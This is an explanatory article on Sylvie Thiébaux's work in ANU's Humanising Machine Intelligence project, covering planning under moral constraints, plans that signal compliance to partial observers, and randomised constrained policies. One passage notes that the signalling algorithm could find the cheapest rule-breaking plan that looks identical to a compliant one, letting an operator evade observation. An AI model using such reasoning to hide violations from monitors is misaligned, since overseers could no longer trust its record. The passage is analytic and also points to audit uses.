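# Sylvie Thiébaux's role in the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University

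## The project and Thiébaux's place in it

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) is a research project at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, in which philosophers, computer scientists, political scientists, lawyers and sociologists study how to build ethical and political values into artificial intelligence (AI). Sylvie Thiébaux, a computer scientist with posts at ANU and in Toulouse, took part as a specialist in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes how to reach a goal, given a model of the possible actions, their effects and their costs. Two papers she co-authored apply planning to moral questions. The first, from 2021, is about plans that an observer can recognise as permissible, and the second, from 2022, is about policies that choose actions at random within moral limits.

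### Origins and aims

HMI started as an entry in a competition run by ANU's Grand Challenges scheme, which funds researchers from different disciplines to work together on a large problem. Four teams pitched for a single award in September 2018. Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a short blog post from the event, reports that HMI presented first. The post includes a photograph of Professor Robert Williamson and notes some overlap with the 3A Institute, another ANU body. *2018 Grand Challenge* (2018), a web page from ANU's School of Philosophy, links HMI to that year's challenge and gives the date 3 October. The public launch came ten months later, on 9 August 2019. ANU invited people to Manning Clark Hall to hear the Vice-Chancellor, Brian Schmidt, open the project and Shannon Vallor, of Santa Clara University and Google, give the keynote. Some accounts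 therefore date HMI to 2018 and others to 2019.

At the launch, ANU promised the project over A$1.5 million a year for at least three years. The philosopher Seth Lazar, then head of the School of Philosophy, led it. Lazar had made his name in the ethics of war, but his *Curriculum Vitae* also lists several papers from the years just before HMI on how a morality of duties should handle risk. One of them, from 2017, concerns a decision that the same agent faces repeatedly. That interest reappears in HMI's research programme.

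ANU announced that the project would design AI that "represents and promotes 'Australian values'". In the same announcement, Lazar said that the project did not presuppose what those values were or that Australia had a single set of them. Australians disagree about morality, as people in any society do, and they settle their disagreements through voting, deliberation, public discussion and press scrutiny. He concluded that "the values we build in should be democratically legitimate".

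This explains where the values should come from but leaves their content open. Lazar said that people must next understand their own values, "and then represent them in a way that a computer can act upon". He also called AI a decision technology, with a picture of the world and a set of goals. That description applies only loosely to a program that recognises faces, but almost literally to a planner, which works from an explicit model and an explicit goal.

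### The research themes

By August 2020 HMI had ten chief investigators, nine research fellows and three PhD students, according to an ANU call for doctoral applicants. In the call, ANU gave the project's aim as "democratically, constitutionally, and culturally legitimate data and AI systems". The group met weekly, and each new student would have supervisors from at least two disciplines. For each problem, researchers would first establish what existing systems do and what risks they carry, then answer the underlying philosophical and technical questions, and only then design technologies and institutions.

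HMI divided this work into four themes. "Automating Governance/Governing Automation" concerned the power that states and companies exercise through data and AI. "Personalisation" covered recommender systems, targeted advertising and individual pricing. "Human-AI Interaction" covered the biases and habits of people who use automated systems, and the worry that relying on machines might weaken moral skill. "Algorithmic Ethics" covered systems that make morally significant changes in the world without a human supervisor deciding each one.

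Planning appears by name in two of these. Under "Algorithmic Ethics", the call listed planning algorithms among the technologies to study, along with robots, autonomous vehicles and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards). It then identified a gap in moral philosophy, which had "at present no sequential moral decision theory" to match the sequential decision theory used in AI.

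AI's version of the theory covers chains of choices in which each action changes what the agent can do next. The designer specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of every outcome, and the costs. An algorithm can then search for the policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the lowest expected total cost over the whole chain.

Moral principles often concern single acts, and they can give bad results when an agent applies them one step at a time. Suppose a rule forbids any act that carries more than a 1% chance of killing someone. A delivery robot whose every trip carries an independent 0.1% chance complies each time, but over a hundred trips the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The rule doesn't specify whether the limit applies to a trip, a day, or the robot's working life, and somebody has to decide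 that before a planner can start.

The call included further questions that bear on planning: how to formalise moral constraints so that they work with the languages of planning and machine learning, and how far computational complexity would limit progress. Another was whether designers should try to approximate moral truth or give due weight to disagreement and uncertainty. Lazar's democratic account is closer to the second option, but the call left this question open.

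The other explicit mention of planning comes under the governance theme. HMI distinguished just power, which does the right things, from legitimate power, which also responds properly to the will of the people under it. A benefits agency might reach the correct decision about every applicant and still owe each of them an explanation. The theme therefore paired philosophical work on why explanations matter with technical work on making planning and machine learning algorithms explicable, meaning people can understand why they produce the decisions they do. Under "Human-AI Interaction", the call also mentioned "providing assurance that the right thing is being done" as well as doing it, and the 2021 paper takes up much the same idea.

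### What a planner does with a moral rule

A delivery problem from the conference poster for *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance* (Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux 2021) shows what the computer scientists had to work with. A truck starts at D and must deliver a package to T and return to D at the lowest cost. It can travel through C or go round by B1. Each road into or out of C costs 1, and each road into or out of B1 costs 2; these costs are invented for illustration.

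The planner takes in an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. In the initial state, the truck is at D with the package on board. In the goal, the package is at T and the truck is back at D. Each action, such as "drive from D to C" or "unload at T", comes with the conditions under which the truck can do it, its effect on the state, and its cost. The planner outputs a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. In the lowest-cost plan here, the truck follows the route D, C, T, C, D, and the total cost is 4.

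This problem has only eight states, since the truck can be in four places and the package is either on board or delivered. Real problems are far bigger. Twenty packages that could each be in any of ten places give 10²⁰ arrangements, too many to check one at a time. Much planning research, including a good part of Thiébaux's, is about heuristics, which are quick estimates of the remaining cost that steer the search towards promising plans.

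Under the moral rule in the poster by Grastien and colleagues, the truck must not cross C with the package on board. The programmer can write this into the model by making "drive into C" available only when the truck is empty, which rules out the plan of cost 4. The best remaining plan is D, B1, T, C, D, which costs 6. It is permissible because the truck has already unloaded when it passes through C. Going via B1 in both directions is also permissible but costs 8.

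Adding a penalty for breaking the rule would not reliably keep the truck to the permissible plan, because the penalty needed depends on the costs of both plans. With a penalty of 1, the forbidden plan would cost 5 and the permissible one 6, so the planner would still choose the forbidden plan. A penalty of 3 raises the forbidden plan's cost to 7, and the planner chooses the permissible one. But if roadworks then add 2 to the outward trip through B1, the permissible plan costs 8 and the planner chooses the forbidden one again. A moral constraint rules out the forbidden plan whatever its cost.

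If the road through B1 closes, the constraint rules out every remaining plan, and the package stays at D even if it contains medicine. The constraint is even more restrictive under uncertainty. If every route carries a small chance of a forced diversion through C, banning any chance of a violation rules out every delivery, so the designer must limit the risk instead. The 2022 paper deals with this kind of problem.

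Somebody also has to state the rule in terms the model contains. "Not in C with the package on board" is easy to state because the model already includes the locations of the truck and the package. Nothing in the model corresponds to "Treat the residents of C fairly", so someone must first decide which states would count as unfair. That is a job for the philosophers and social scientists, or for the democratic process that Lazar had in mind.

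### Thiébaux's career and role

Thiébaux brought long experience of the technical half of this work. She took her doctorate at the University of Rennes in 1995. According to her ANU homepage, she worked at INRIA, the French institute for computer science, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, before joining the university. Between 2003 and 2016 she also held several roles at National ICT Australia, a research organisation that later became part of CSIRO, and directed its Canberra laboratory of 150 staff and doctoral students. *HEROIC*, a collection of four researchers' CVs by Thiébaux, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, adds that she became an editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2020.

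Her applied work has mostly been in energy and transport. One project coordinated household solar panels and batteries on Bruny Island in Tasmania to support the local network while still earning money for their owners. Another, with Airbus, planned flights under uncertainty. Before HMI began, she had also developed algorithms for planning under limits on risk. None of this work was about ethics, but a philosopher who wants to keep a moral risk below a threshold needs mathematics similar to what an engineer uses to limit a mission's chance of failure.

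The evidence that Thiébaux belonged to HMI is good. Her homepage lists the project among her research. The 2021 poster gives "HMI, Australian National University" as the affiliation of all three authors, describes the research as part of HMI, and acknowledges discussions with the project's members. Her co-authors also fit the project's design. Claire Benn is a philosopher who has also written with Lazar on automated influence. Alban Grastien is a computer scientist whom ANU's notices of HMI teaching list as one of the project's research fellows. He and a colleague, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, taught a course that covered AI techniques for decisions under uncertainty and their moral and social implications.

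Her formal title is less clear. The 2020 call mentions ten chief investigators without naming them, and neither her homepage nor the poster identifies her as one. A professor of her seniority would be an obvious candidate, but that is an inference. HMI is also absent from the collaborations she selected for the *HEROIC* CV, which mainly lists planning and scheduling projects. The omission suggests that HMI was one of her many commitments, but it doesn't cast doubt on her membership. Her ANU research profile lists 17 finished projects, on subjects as far apart as electricity networks and the early detection of ovarian cancer.

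Thiébaux has said little publicly about the ethics of AI. Her homepage describes HMI in one sentence, as a joint effort by several disciplines towards "a more ethical future" for the technology. The launch invitation uses nearly the same words, so the sentence is weak evidence of her own opinions. Lazar makes the case for democratically legitimate values, and nothing on record shows whether Thiébaux agrees with it. The argument she has published is narrower. In the 2021 paper, she and her co-authors observe that others have turned ethical considerations into constraints, which make some actions permissible and others impermissible, and they argue that an agent should also be seen to comply. The paper has three authors, so it is not possible to say which parts of the argument began with her.

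### After the first three years

Lazar led HMI until 2021, according to his CV. He stayed at ANU, where he runs the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab, and in 2026 his CV listed him as an incoming professor at Johns Hopkins University. By 2023 the computer scientist Lexing Xie was directing HMI, which had grown to more than 40 academics, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), the notice for a talk by Xie, describes three HMI projects. One analysed over 100,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another modelled how attention moves between items online, and the third built a tool that shows changes to a dataset as a kind of cartoon strip. None of the three involves planning, but this is weak evidence about HMI's other projects because the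 talk covered only a few.

In July 2026 ANU's *Intelligent Systems* page still listed HMI as a group in the School of Computing, separate from Planning and Optimisation, the group Thiébaux lists on her homepage. It is unclear how active HMI remains. Xie now directs the ANU Integrated AI Network, a wider body that connects AI researchers across the university and covers ethics and regulation, among other subjects. ANU does not present the network as HMI's successor.

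Thiébaux's later work returned to planning in general, though some of HMI's concerns have counterparts in it. From 2022 to 2025 she coordinated TUPLES, a European Union project with €4.4 million in funding. Its partners, which included Airbus and universities in Belgium, Germany and Italy, set out to build planning and scheduling methods that handle large problems while remaining transparent, robust and safe. They tested their ideas on uses including aircraft operations, waste collection and sports management. Here "safe" and "transparent" are engineering requirements, and a transparent scheduler need not respect any moral constraint. In 2024 she also co-wrote a paper on explaining which policies are possible in a problem with uncertain outcomes, by working out how the policies' properties depend on one another.

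Her most recent prominent talk was "Graph Learning for Planning", a keynote at a 2025 conference on knowledge representation, reported in ANU's article *From Melbourne to Dublin* (May 2026). The talk was about representing planning problems for graph neural networks, which learn from objects and the links between them. The article also quotes Charles Gretton, a colleague and former doctoral student of hers, calling for machines that "deliberate in a safe and trustworthy way". Thiébaux's own remarks in the article are about the planning community and how it welcomes newcomers.

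## Plans that an observer can recognise as permissible

### What a partial observer can conclude

The delivery truck that goes out through B1 and comes home empty through C has kept the rule. But observers who learn only that the truck stopped at B1 at some point in the day can't rule out that it carried the package out through C and came home through B1. Grastien and colleagues presented a paper on this problem at a conference on AI, ethics and society in May 2021. Even when an agent breaks no rule, the record of its actions can be equally consistent with a breach. People may then lose trust in the agent, work with it less efficiently, or intervene unnecessarily, which can be dangerous. Grastien and colleagues propose that agents should choose only plans that are "unambiguously permissible", which they call acceptable.

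An observer can seldom prove that an agent's plan is permissible. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) deals with software that checks whether agents follow rules, such as a ban on robots entering occupied offices. With partial knowledge of the agents' actions, the monitor can establish that a robot broke the ban but not that it complied, because a single sighting can reveal a violation, while confirming compliance would take a complete record of where the robot went. Grastien and colleagues therefore need an observer who accepts weaker evidence than proof, and they use the cost of plans to decide how strong that evidence must be.

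### The test for an acceptable plan

Two plans are observationally equivalent if they give the observer the same observations. Let *p* be the cheapest permissible plan, and let *i* be the cheapest impermissible plan that is observationally equivalent to *p*. Then *p* is acceptable if

cost(*i*) − cost(*p*) ≥ δ

where δ is a threshold, in the same units as the costs. If no impermissible plan fits the observations, there is nothing to mistake *p* for, and it passes at any threshold.

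The test assumes that the observer takes the agent to be rational in the narrow sense that it avoids plans with a much higher cost than necessary. An impermissible plan that costs far more than a permissible one is then a poor explanation of what the observer saw. The observer can dismiss such a plan, which the poster by Grastien and colleagues describes as "impermissible but irrational".

Comparing *i* with *p* makes more sense as a guard against an operator who wants to break the rule and look innocent than against one who cares about neither the rule nor appearances. The indifferent operator would send the truck through C both ways and report nothing, which costs less than either *i* or *p*, so a report from B1 would already count in the truck's favour. If *i* costs at least δ more than *p*, an operator who wants to look innocent can do so at lower cost by obeying the rule.

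That reasoning holds only if the model's costs are the ones that matter to the operator. With a δ of 1, a bribe of 5 for taking the package through C would make the deception worthwhile again.

### The algorithm

Grastien and colleagues find an acceptable plan by repeating four steps:

1. Find the cheapest permissible plan *p* whose observation is not yet on the forbidden list.
2. Find the cheapest impermissible plan *i* that produces the same observation.
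3. If cost(*i*) − cost(*p*) is at least δ, return *p*.
4. Otherwise, add that observation to the forbidden list and go back to step 1.

The fourth step discards every plan that produces the same observation as *p*, but none of these plans is acceptable. Step 1 chose *p* as the lowest-cost plan, so any other permissible plan *q* with the same observation costs at least as much. The impermissible plan *i* depends only on the observation, so it is the same for both. The gap for *q* is therefore no larger than the gap for *p*, which was already too small. Because the permissible plans are generated in order of increasing cost, the first one to pass is the lowest-cost acceptable plan.

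### The delivery truck again

In the poster, the truck can send messages from B1 and two other places, B2 and B3, at a cost of 0.1 per message. A message gives the truck's location but not the time or the direction of travel. After the truck returns to D, the observer receives the messages in the order the truck sent them.

The following numbers are illustrative. Roads at C still cost 1 each and roads at B1 cost 2. A third route runs from D to B2 (cost 2), then to B3 (cost 1) and then to T (cost 2). The truck sends at most one message per stop, and δ is 1.

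| Round | Messages | Cheapest permissible plan | Cheapest impermissible match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | D, B1, T, C, D: 6 | D, C, T, C, D: 4 | −2 |
| 2 | B1 | D, B1, T, C, D: 6.1 | D, C, T, B1, D: 6.1 | 0 |
| 3 | B2 | D, B2, B3, T, C, D: 7.1 | D, C, T, B3, B2, D: 7.1 | 0 |
| 4 | B3 | D, B2, B3, T, C, D: 7.1 | D, C, T, B3, B2, D: 7.1 | 0 |
| 5 | B2, then B3 | D, B2, B3, T, C, D: 7.2 | D, C, D, B2, B3, T, C, D: 9.2 | 2 |

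In the second round, the truck reports from B1, but this doesn't help the observer because driving the same loop backwards produces the same report. A single message from the longer route has the same flaw. Two messages in order show the direction of travel, because a truck returning by this route would normally report B3 before B2. To break the rule and still report B2 first, the truck would have to make a pointless detour, such as driving into C with the package, turning back to D and setting out again by the long route. The gap is now 2, and the algorithm accepts the plan.

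The accepted plan has a cost of 7.2, compared with 6 for the lowest-cost permissible plan. The extra 1.2 serves only to let an observer see that the plan complies, and does not make delivery faster or compliance better.

If δ is raised to 3, the procedure never ends. No plan can pass, because the truck could always begin with a detour into C and back to D with the package on board, which adds 2 to the cost and no messages. The four steps have no rule for giving up, and the truck can drive in circles and send longer and longer series of messages, each a new observation to test and forbid. If there were only finitely many possible observations, the list would eventually cover them all and step 1 would fail, ending the search. A limit on plan cost has the same effect here, since every road costs at least 1 and only finitely many plans fit within the limit.

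### How hard the problem is

Grastien and colleagues proved that deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as difficult as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. Some of those problems provably need more than a polynomial amount of memory, so no algorithm can solve every signalling problem with only a polynomial amount.

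Ordinary planning is easier. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen 2004) summarises the main results. With one known starting state and predictable actions, deciding whether a plan exists is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. If the starting state is unknown and nothing can be observed along the way, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete. A model with *n* yes-or-no facts has up to 2ⁿ states, but a planner without observations must work with sets of possible states, and there can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ of these. Ten facts give up to 1,024 states and more than 10³⁰⁸ sets.

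Signalling appears to need similar bookkeeping, though here the observer is the one who can't see. To judge whether a series of messages is safe, one has to consider every place a rule-breaking truck could have reached while sending them, and the cost of getting there. Finding *p* or *i* in the first round is still an ordinary planning problem, but later rounds get harder as the list of forbidden observations grows.

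A hardness result describes the worst case, and many practical problems may be much easier. Grastien and colleagues also ran their algorithm, but they call the results preliminary and discuss possible improvements to the method.

### Why appearances might matter morally

It is an ethical question whether anyone should pay 20% more for a delivery in order to look innocent. Thiébaux's two co-authors, Benn and Grastien, took it up without her in a companion paper from the same month, *Reducing moral ambiguity in partially observed human–robot interactions* (2021). They argue that a robot needs to convey that it understands the moral rules and is committed to them, and that it may have to demonstrate this through its behaviour. They propose a broad constraint that, roughly, a robot should avoid behaviour that could appear impermissible, even if it is permissible. People sometimes hold one another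 to a similar standard, as when a judge steps aside from a friend's case despite being sure of judging it fairly.

There is some evidence that innocent behaviour can mislead. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) discusses experiments on robots that ask for clarification whenever a command is ambiguous. If told to punch a student, such a robot asks which one. People who saw such exchanges believed more strongly that the robot considered the act permissible, even though they had thought otherwise before. They also came to regard the act as more permissible themselves. This second effect supports Benn and Grastien's case because it means that a misleading appearance can damage more than the robot's reputation. But the misunderstanding came from conversation, and the experiments don't show that taking a less efficient route would prevent one.

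Taken literally, the constraint is too strict, since almost anything could appear impermissible to someone who saw little enough of it. Benn and Grastien modify the constraint through a series of cases to take account of preferences and probabilities, and they show that it can also reflect different attitudes to risk. The δ test is a version based on preferences, in which the observer assumes that the truck would rather spend less.

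The gap can be converted into odds if we assume the observer takes a plan's probability to be proportional to e^(−cost), a common model of a roughly rational agent. In the truck example, the gap of 2 makes *p* about e², or 7.4, times as likely as *i*. But two other impermissible plans also cost 9.2 and produce the same messages. In one of them, the truck reaches T by the long route, carries the package on into C, and then returns to T to unload. Counting all three impermissible plans lowers the odds in favour of *p* to about 2.5 to 1. The δ test doesn't account for this because it compares only the lowest-cost plan of each kind, so a designer who cared about probabilities would want a larger margin where there are many ways to break the rule.

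### Where the signal can fail

The observer can interpret the signal only if they know the truck's options and costs, at least approximately. Suppose drivers at D often set out, realise they have forgotten paperwork, and turn back. An observer who knows this will no longer find it absurd that the truck entered C, returned to D and left again by the long route. The plan that passed in round 5 becomes ambiguous, although neither the truck nor the roads have changed. The planner therefore needs an accurate model of the observer's beliefs as well as of the world.

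According to Grastien and colleagues, a signalling agent communicates its understanding of the moral constraints and its commitment to them. But the messages support only a narrower conclusion, that the truck probably kept the rule on this trip. An operator who thought the rule was nonsense but wanted to keep the contract would choose the same plan, and might send the truck through C with the package whenever nobody was checking. The narrower conclusion may be enough for a delivery company's customers, but it gives them little reason to trust the truck in situations where it sends no messages.

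The method could help a dishonest operator, because step 2 computes the most efficient way to break the rule while leaving the same record as a permissible plan. Auditors could use the same calculation to find which records don't rule out a violation and where they need another checkpoint.

An agent that performs only unambiguously permissible plans must do nothing if no such plan exists. That is a serious drawback when the only fault in a permissible plan is that somebody might misread it. Benn and Grastien's adjustable constraint leaves more room to weigh the harm of inaction against the risk of being misread. In my illustrative network, a δ of 2 permits a delivery and a δ of 3 forbids all of them, so much depends on the value somebody chooses for δ.

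### Signals in front of real observers

Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) tried a related idea on people in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*. They say that earlier work had used behaviour to communicate an agent's goals but not what the agent is trying to avoid. They don't cite the 2021 paper, in which Grastien and colleagues had come close to doing the latter. The observer in the 2021 paper sees too little, whereas the observer here can watch the robot the whole time but suspects its motives, like a householder who wonders whether a cleaning robot is after the valuables.

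Rani and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded only for breaking the householder's rules, and calculate how much each action in each state would be worth to it. They use this value, Q, in two ways. In "preemptive commitment", the real robot receives a heavy penalty until Q reaches zero, so it moves quickly to a position from which it can no longer break a rule, for instance by closing the door to the room with the valuables. In "legible avoidance", the robot favours actions that would be least useful to the rule-breaker. It follows the policy π that minimises the sum of Q(*s*, π(*s*)) over all states *s*, provided that its own task still earns at least a set value ℓ.

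The researchers tested both methods on four kinds of grid world. Commitment was possible in only two of them, because the others had no door to close. Commitment took less than 0.05 seconds to compute even on the largest grids, while avoidance took between about 0.14 and 24.4 seconds.

In the user study, 30 people recruited online played the caretaker of a workspace containing a valuable item. An unknown person had sent in a robot for unknown reasons, and the caretaker could stop it at any time. Each participant watched three simulated robots: one took the most efficient route, one used commitment and one used avoidance. Participants then rated the robots on scales from 1 to 7.

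| Average rating, or number of people | Efficient route | Commitment | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to intend damage | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Seemed to hide its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Predictability | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Reliability | 5.37 | 4.90 | 5.73 |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| Stopped the robot (of 30) | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Avoidance did significantly better than both alternatives on the first three measures, and better than commitment on reliability. Overall trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.127), so the study doesn't support the hypothesis that signalling raises it. Participants also did not feel significantly safer about letting either signalling robot act on its own.

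Commitment offered the strongest guarantee, since a robot that has shut itself out of the room cannot take anything from it. Yet twice as many people stopped that robot as stopped the efficient one. Rani and colleagues suggest that people stopped it because its route passed closer to the valuable item before it made a violation impossible. They give no significance test for the stopping rates, and eight people out of 30 is a small number, but the result points to a gap in the 2021 test, which judges a complete record. The truck's observer reads the messages after the truck is home, when it is too late to interfere, but a caretaker watching a plan unfold may stop it before seeing the reassuring part.

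## Randomised policies under moral constraints

In the 2021 paper, every action has a known effect, so a planner can guarantee that the truck follows its rule. When outcomes are uncertain, the designer may instead have to limit the average harm an agent causes. The best policy within such a limit may require the agent to choose some of its actions at random.

*Stochastic Policies in Morally Constrained (C-)SSPs* (2022) concerns randomised policies under moral constraints. Thiébaux wrote it with Charles Evans, Claire Benn, Ignacio Ojea Quintana and Pamela Robinson. It is on pages 253 to 264 of the conference proceedings, according to the contents list in dblp's *AIES 2022*. The conference, on AI, ethics and society, met online and at Keble College, Oxford, from 1 to 3 August 2022, according to its programme (AIES, 2022). Robinson is a philosopher, and the papers PhilPeople lists for her deal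 with moral uncertainty and with disagreement in the design of AI.

The paper's link to HMI is probable but indirect. In the profile *Claire Benn*, Benn mentions a research fellowship on the project, and both Benn and Thiébaux gave HMI as their affiliation in 2021. The explanation below of why randomised policies arise, and of the moral arguments about them, draws on other work and should not be taken as the 2022 paper's argument.

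### SSPs and constrained SSPs

A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is the problem of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost when actions have uncertain outcomes. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, define an SSP by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of goal states, the actions available in each state, a positive cost *C*(*a*) for each action, and a probability *P*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The solution is a policy that is certain to reach a goal eventually, at the lowest expected cost.

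An SSP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it prescribes the same action every time the agent is in the same state. The lowest expected cost from a state, *V*(*s*), satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

The value in square brackets is the expected cost of taking *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. Tossing a coin between two actions gives an average of their values, which can't be lower than the smaller one.

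In a constrained SSP (C-SSP), each action has one or more secondary costs in addition to the primary cost that the planner minimises. A policy is feasible if the expected total of each secondary cost is within a set limit, and the optimal policy is the feasible one with the lowest expected primary cost. In a moral application, a secondary cost might count the people whom a robot disturbs or injures.

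The argument against choosing actions at random does not hold under a limit on average harm, because such a limit covers everything that might happen under the policy. Whether the agent can take a harmful action in one state without exceeding the limit therefore depends on how often it would cause harm in other states.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to another floor. It can call a service lift, which takes one minute and works half the time. If the lift fails, the robot is back where it started. It can also take a corridor, which takes one minute and is clear half the time. If the corridor is blocked, the robot has to go through a ward, which takes another minute and wakes four patients. The hospital allows the robot to wake at most one patient per delivery on average.

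The numbers in this invented hospital example come from the slides for Schmalz and Trevizan (2024), *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. Always calling the lift takes two minutes on average and wakes nobody. On average, always taking the corridor takes 1.5 minutes but wakes two patients, which is over the limit. If the robot tosses a fair coin once per delivery to choose a route and then keeps to it, it takes 1.75 minutes and wakes one patient on average. This is within the limit and faster than always calling the lift, the only deterministic policy that meets the limit.

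The robot could also choose afresh each time it is at the starting point. To find the right probabilities, let *x* be the expected number of times per delivery that the robot takes each action. Every delivery ends through the lift or the corridor, the ward follows half of all corridor trips, and the limit applies to the ward. The planner therefore has to minimise

*x*(lift) + *x*(corridor) + *x*(ward)

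subject to

- 0.5 *x*(lift) + *x*(corridor) = 1
- *x*(ward) = 0.5 *x*(corridor)
- 4 *x*(ward) ≤ 1

with no *x* below zero. This is a linear program, a type of problem for which efficient methods exist. Substituting the first two conditions into the total gives 2 − 0.5 *x*(corridor), so the robot should use the corridor as much as the limit allows. The solution is one lift call, half a corridor trip and a quarter of a ward crossing per delivery, which adds up to 1.75 minutes.

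The probability of an action in a state is its share of all the actions taken there. The lift's share is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3, and the corridor's is 1/3. The slides give 0.5 for each, which is correct only if the robot tosses a coin once at the start. If it chooses afresh at every visit, each lift failure gives it another chance to pick the corridor, and a fair coin would send it there in two deliveries out of three.

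| Policy | Average minutes | Average patients woken | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the lift | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Always the corridor | 1.5 | 2 | no |
| One fair toss per delivery | 1.75 | 1 | yes |
| Fresh choice, lift with probability 1/2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | no |
| Fresh choice, lift with probability 2/3 | 1.75 | 1 | yes |

### How planners find these policies

The linear program for the hospital has three unknowns, but a realistic problem needs one for every action in every state, and there may be billions of states. Before HMI, Thiébaux and her colleagues had built i-dual and i²-dual, the first heuristic search algorithms for C-SSPs, for missions with bounded risk. Both begin by solving a linear program for a small part of the problem, using estimates of the costs beyond its edge. They then add the states that the current solution would reach and solve again, until the policy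 leads all the way to the goal. The final policy is optimal as long as the estimates are never too high. i²-dual, which Trevizan, Thiébaux and Haslum published in 2017, builds the estimates into the linear program itself.

CARL, the algorithm that Schmalz and Trevizan introduced in 2025, replaces the limit with a penalty of λ minutes for each patient woken. For any fixed λ the problem is an ordinary SSP, which fast algorithms can solve. CARL starts with λ = 0, at which the corridor is best and the robot wakes too many patients, so it raises λ. At λ = 1 the lift is best and the robot wakes fewer patients than the limit allows, so the penalty is too high. CARL settles at λ = 0.25, where the corridor's 1.5 minutes plus a penalty of 0.5 equal the lift's two minutes. It then mixes the tied policies in the proportions that meet the limit.

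CARL solved 1,264 of the 1,290 problems in the authors' benchmarks, while the best earlier methods, a family that includes i-dual and i²-dual, solved 808. Where every algorithm solved every instance, CARL was on average ten times as fast as the best competing algorithm.

A fixed penalty cannot replace the limit here, just as it could not for the truck crossing C. An ordinary planner always chooses the corridor if the penalty is below 0.25 minutes and always chooses the lift if it is above. If the lift deteriorates and works only a quarter of the time, the lift policy takes four minutes on average, and the penalty implied by the limit rises to 1.25 minutes.

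A moral limit in a C-SSP therefore implies an exchange rate between harm and time, though nobody chooses that rate directly. The figure of 0.25 minutes changes whenever the lift changes, so it does not measure how much the hospital values a patient's sleep.

### What a limit on the average allows

Under the optimal policy, three in four deliveries wake nobody and one in four wakes four patients. The policy uses the entire allowance because any unused part could have saved time. A hospital that sets the limit at one patient per delivery should therefore expect an average of one, even if it meant the limit as a worst case.

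An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. A one-in-four chance of waking four patients and a one-in-400 chance of waking 400 both have an expected value of one. A designer who cares about the difference can limit the probability of a violation instead, by assigning a secondary cost of 1 the first time the robot breaks the rule and 0 for any later violation. The expected cost is then the probability of at least one violation. Thiébaux had worked on richer limits of this kind, as the titles in the bibliography *Sylvie Thiébaux* show. Papers from 2018 and 2021 deal with probabilistic constraints in linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, such as "never enter the ward before the nurse has left". *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that learn from rewards. Its algorithm looks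 for the policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy a probabilistic rule about what the agent ought to do.

Limits on probability still don't settle when the constraint should be applied. Before the toss, the robot is within its limit. If the toss selects the corridor, the expected number of patients woken rises to two, and once the robot reaches the ward door it is certain to wake four. Someone who thinks of a moral constraint as a ban on certain acts will want to apply it at the door, where it makes little difference that the robot might have gone another way.

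Moral philosophers have paid more attention to cases without this difficulty. Many debates in ethics centre on thought experiments in which the agent knows exactly what each action will do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out. In the usual trolley problem, turning the trolley is certain to kill one person and leaving it is certain to kill five. Critics of theories with moral constraints say they give poor verdicts when an act has only some probability of breaking a constraint. Lee-Stronach defends these theories in *Morality, Uncertainty*, arguing that the debate has failed to distinguish several types of them and proving which types can meet certain formal conditions. A common response is to permit an act if the probability of a violation is below a threshold, but it is hard to justify a threshold of 5% rather than 4%. The C-SSP's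 limit raises the same difficulty, and HMI called for a sequential moral decision theory partly to fill this gap.

Randomising has no purpose under an absolute moral ban, where the limit on harm is zero. As Schmalz and Trevizan explain, any stochastic policy is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. Secondary costs, which here measure harm, can't be negative, so a mixture can average zero harm only if every policy in it causes zero harm. The policy with the lowest primary cost is then at least as good as the mixture. Whether to randomise therefore becomes a question only once somebody has decided to tolerate some violations.

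### Reasons for and against randomising

In the example, randomising makes deliveries 15 seconds (12.5%) faster than the best deterministic policy. That matters little for most medicines, but a similar saving in an emergency service could save lives, so there would be moral reasons both for and against randomising. The optimal stochastic policy is also easier to compute. According to the 2024 slides by Schmalz and Trevizan, finding it is in P, the class of problems solvable in time that grows polynomially with their size. Finding the best deterministic policy is an NP problem, for which no polynomial method is known. Size here is the number of states and actions, so even the easier problem can be enormous.

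In some cases only a randomised policy is feasible. Suppose deliveries can go through ward A or ward B. Each delivery wakes two patients in the ward it passes through, and the limit for each ward is an average of one patient woken per delivery. Always using the same route breaks that ward's limit, but choosing the route by a fair coin toss satisfies both limits. Randomising also seems fairer, since it doesn't put the whole burden on one ward.

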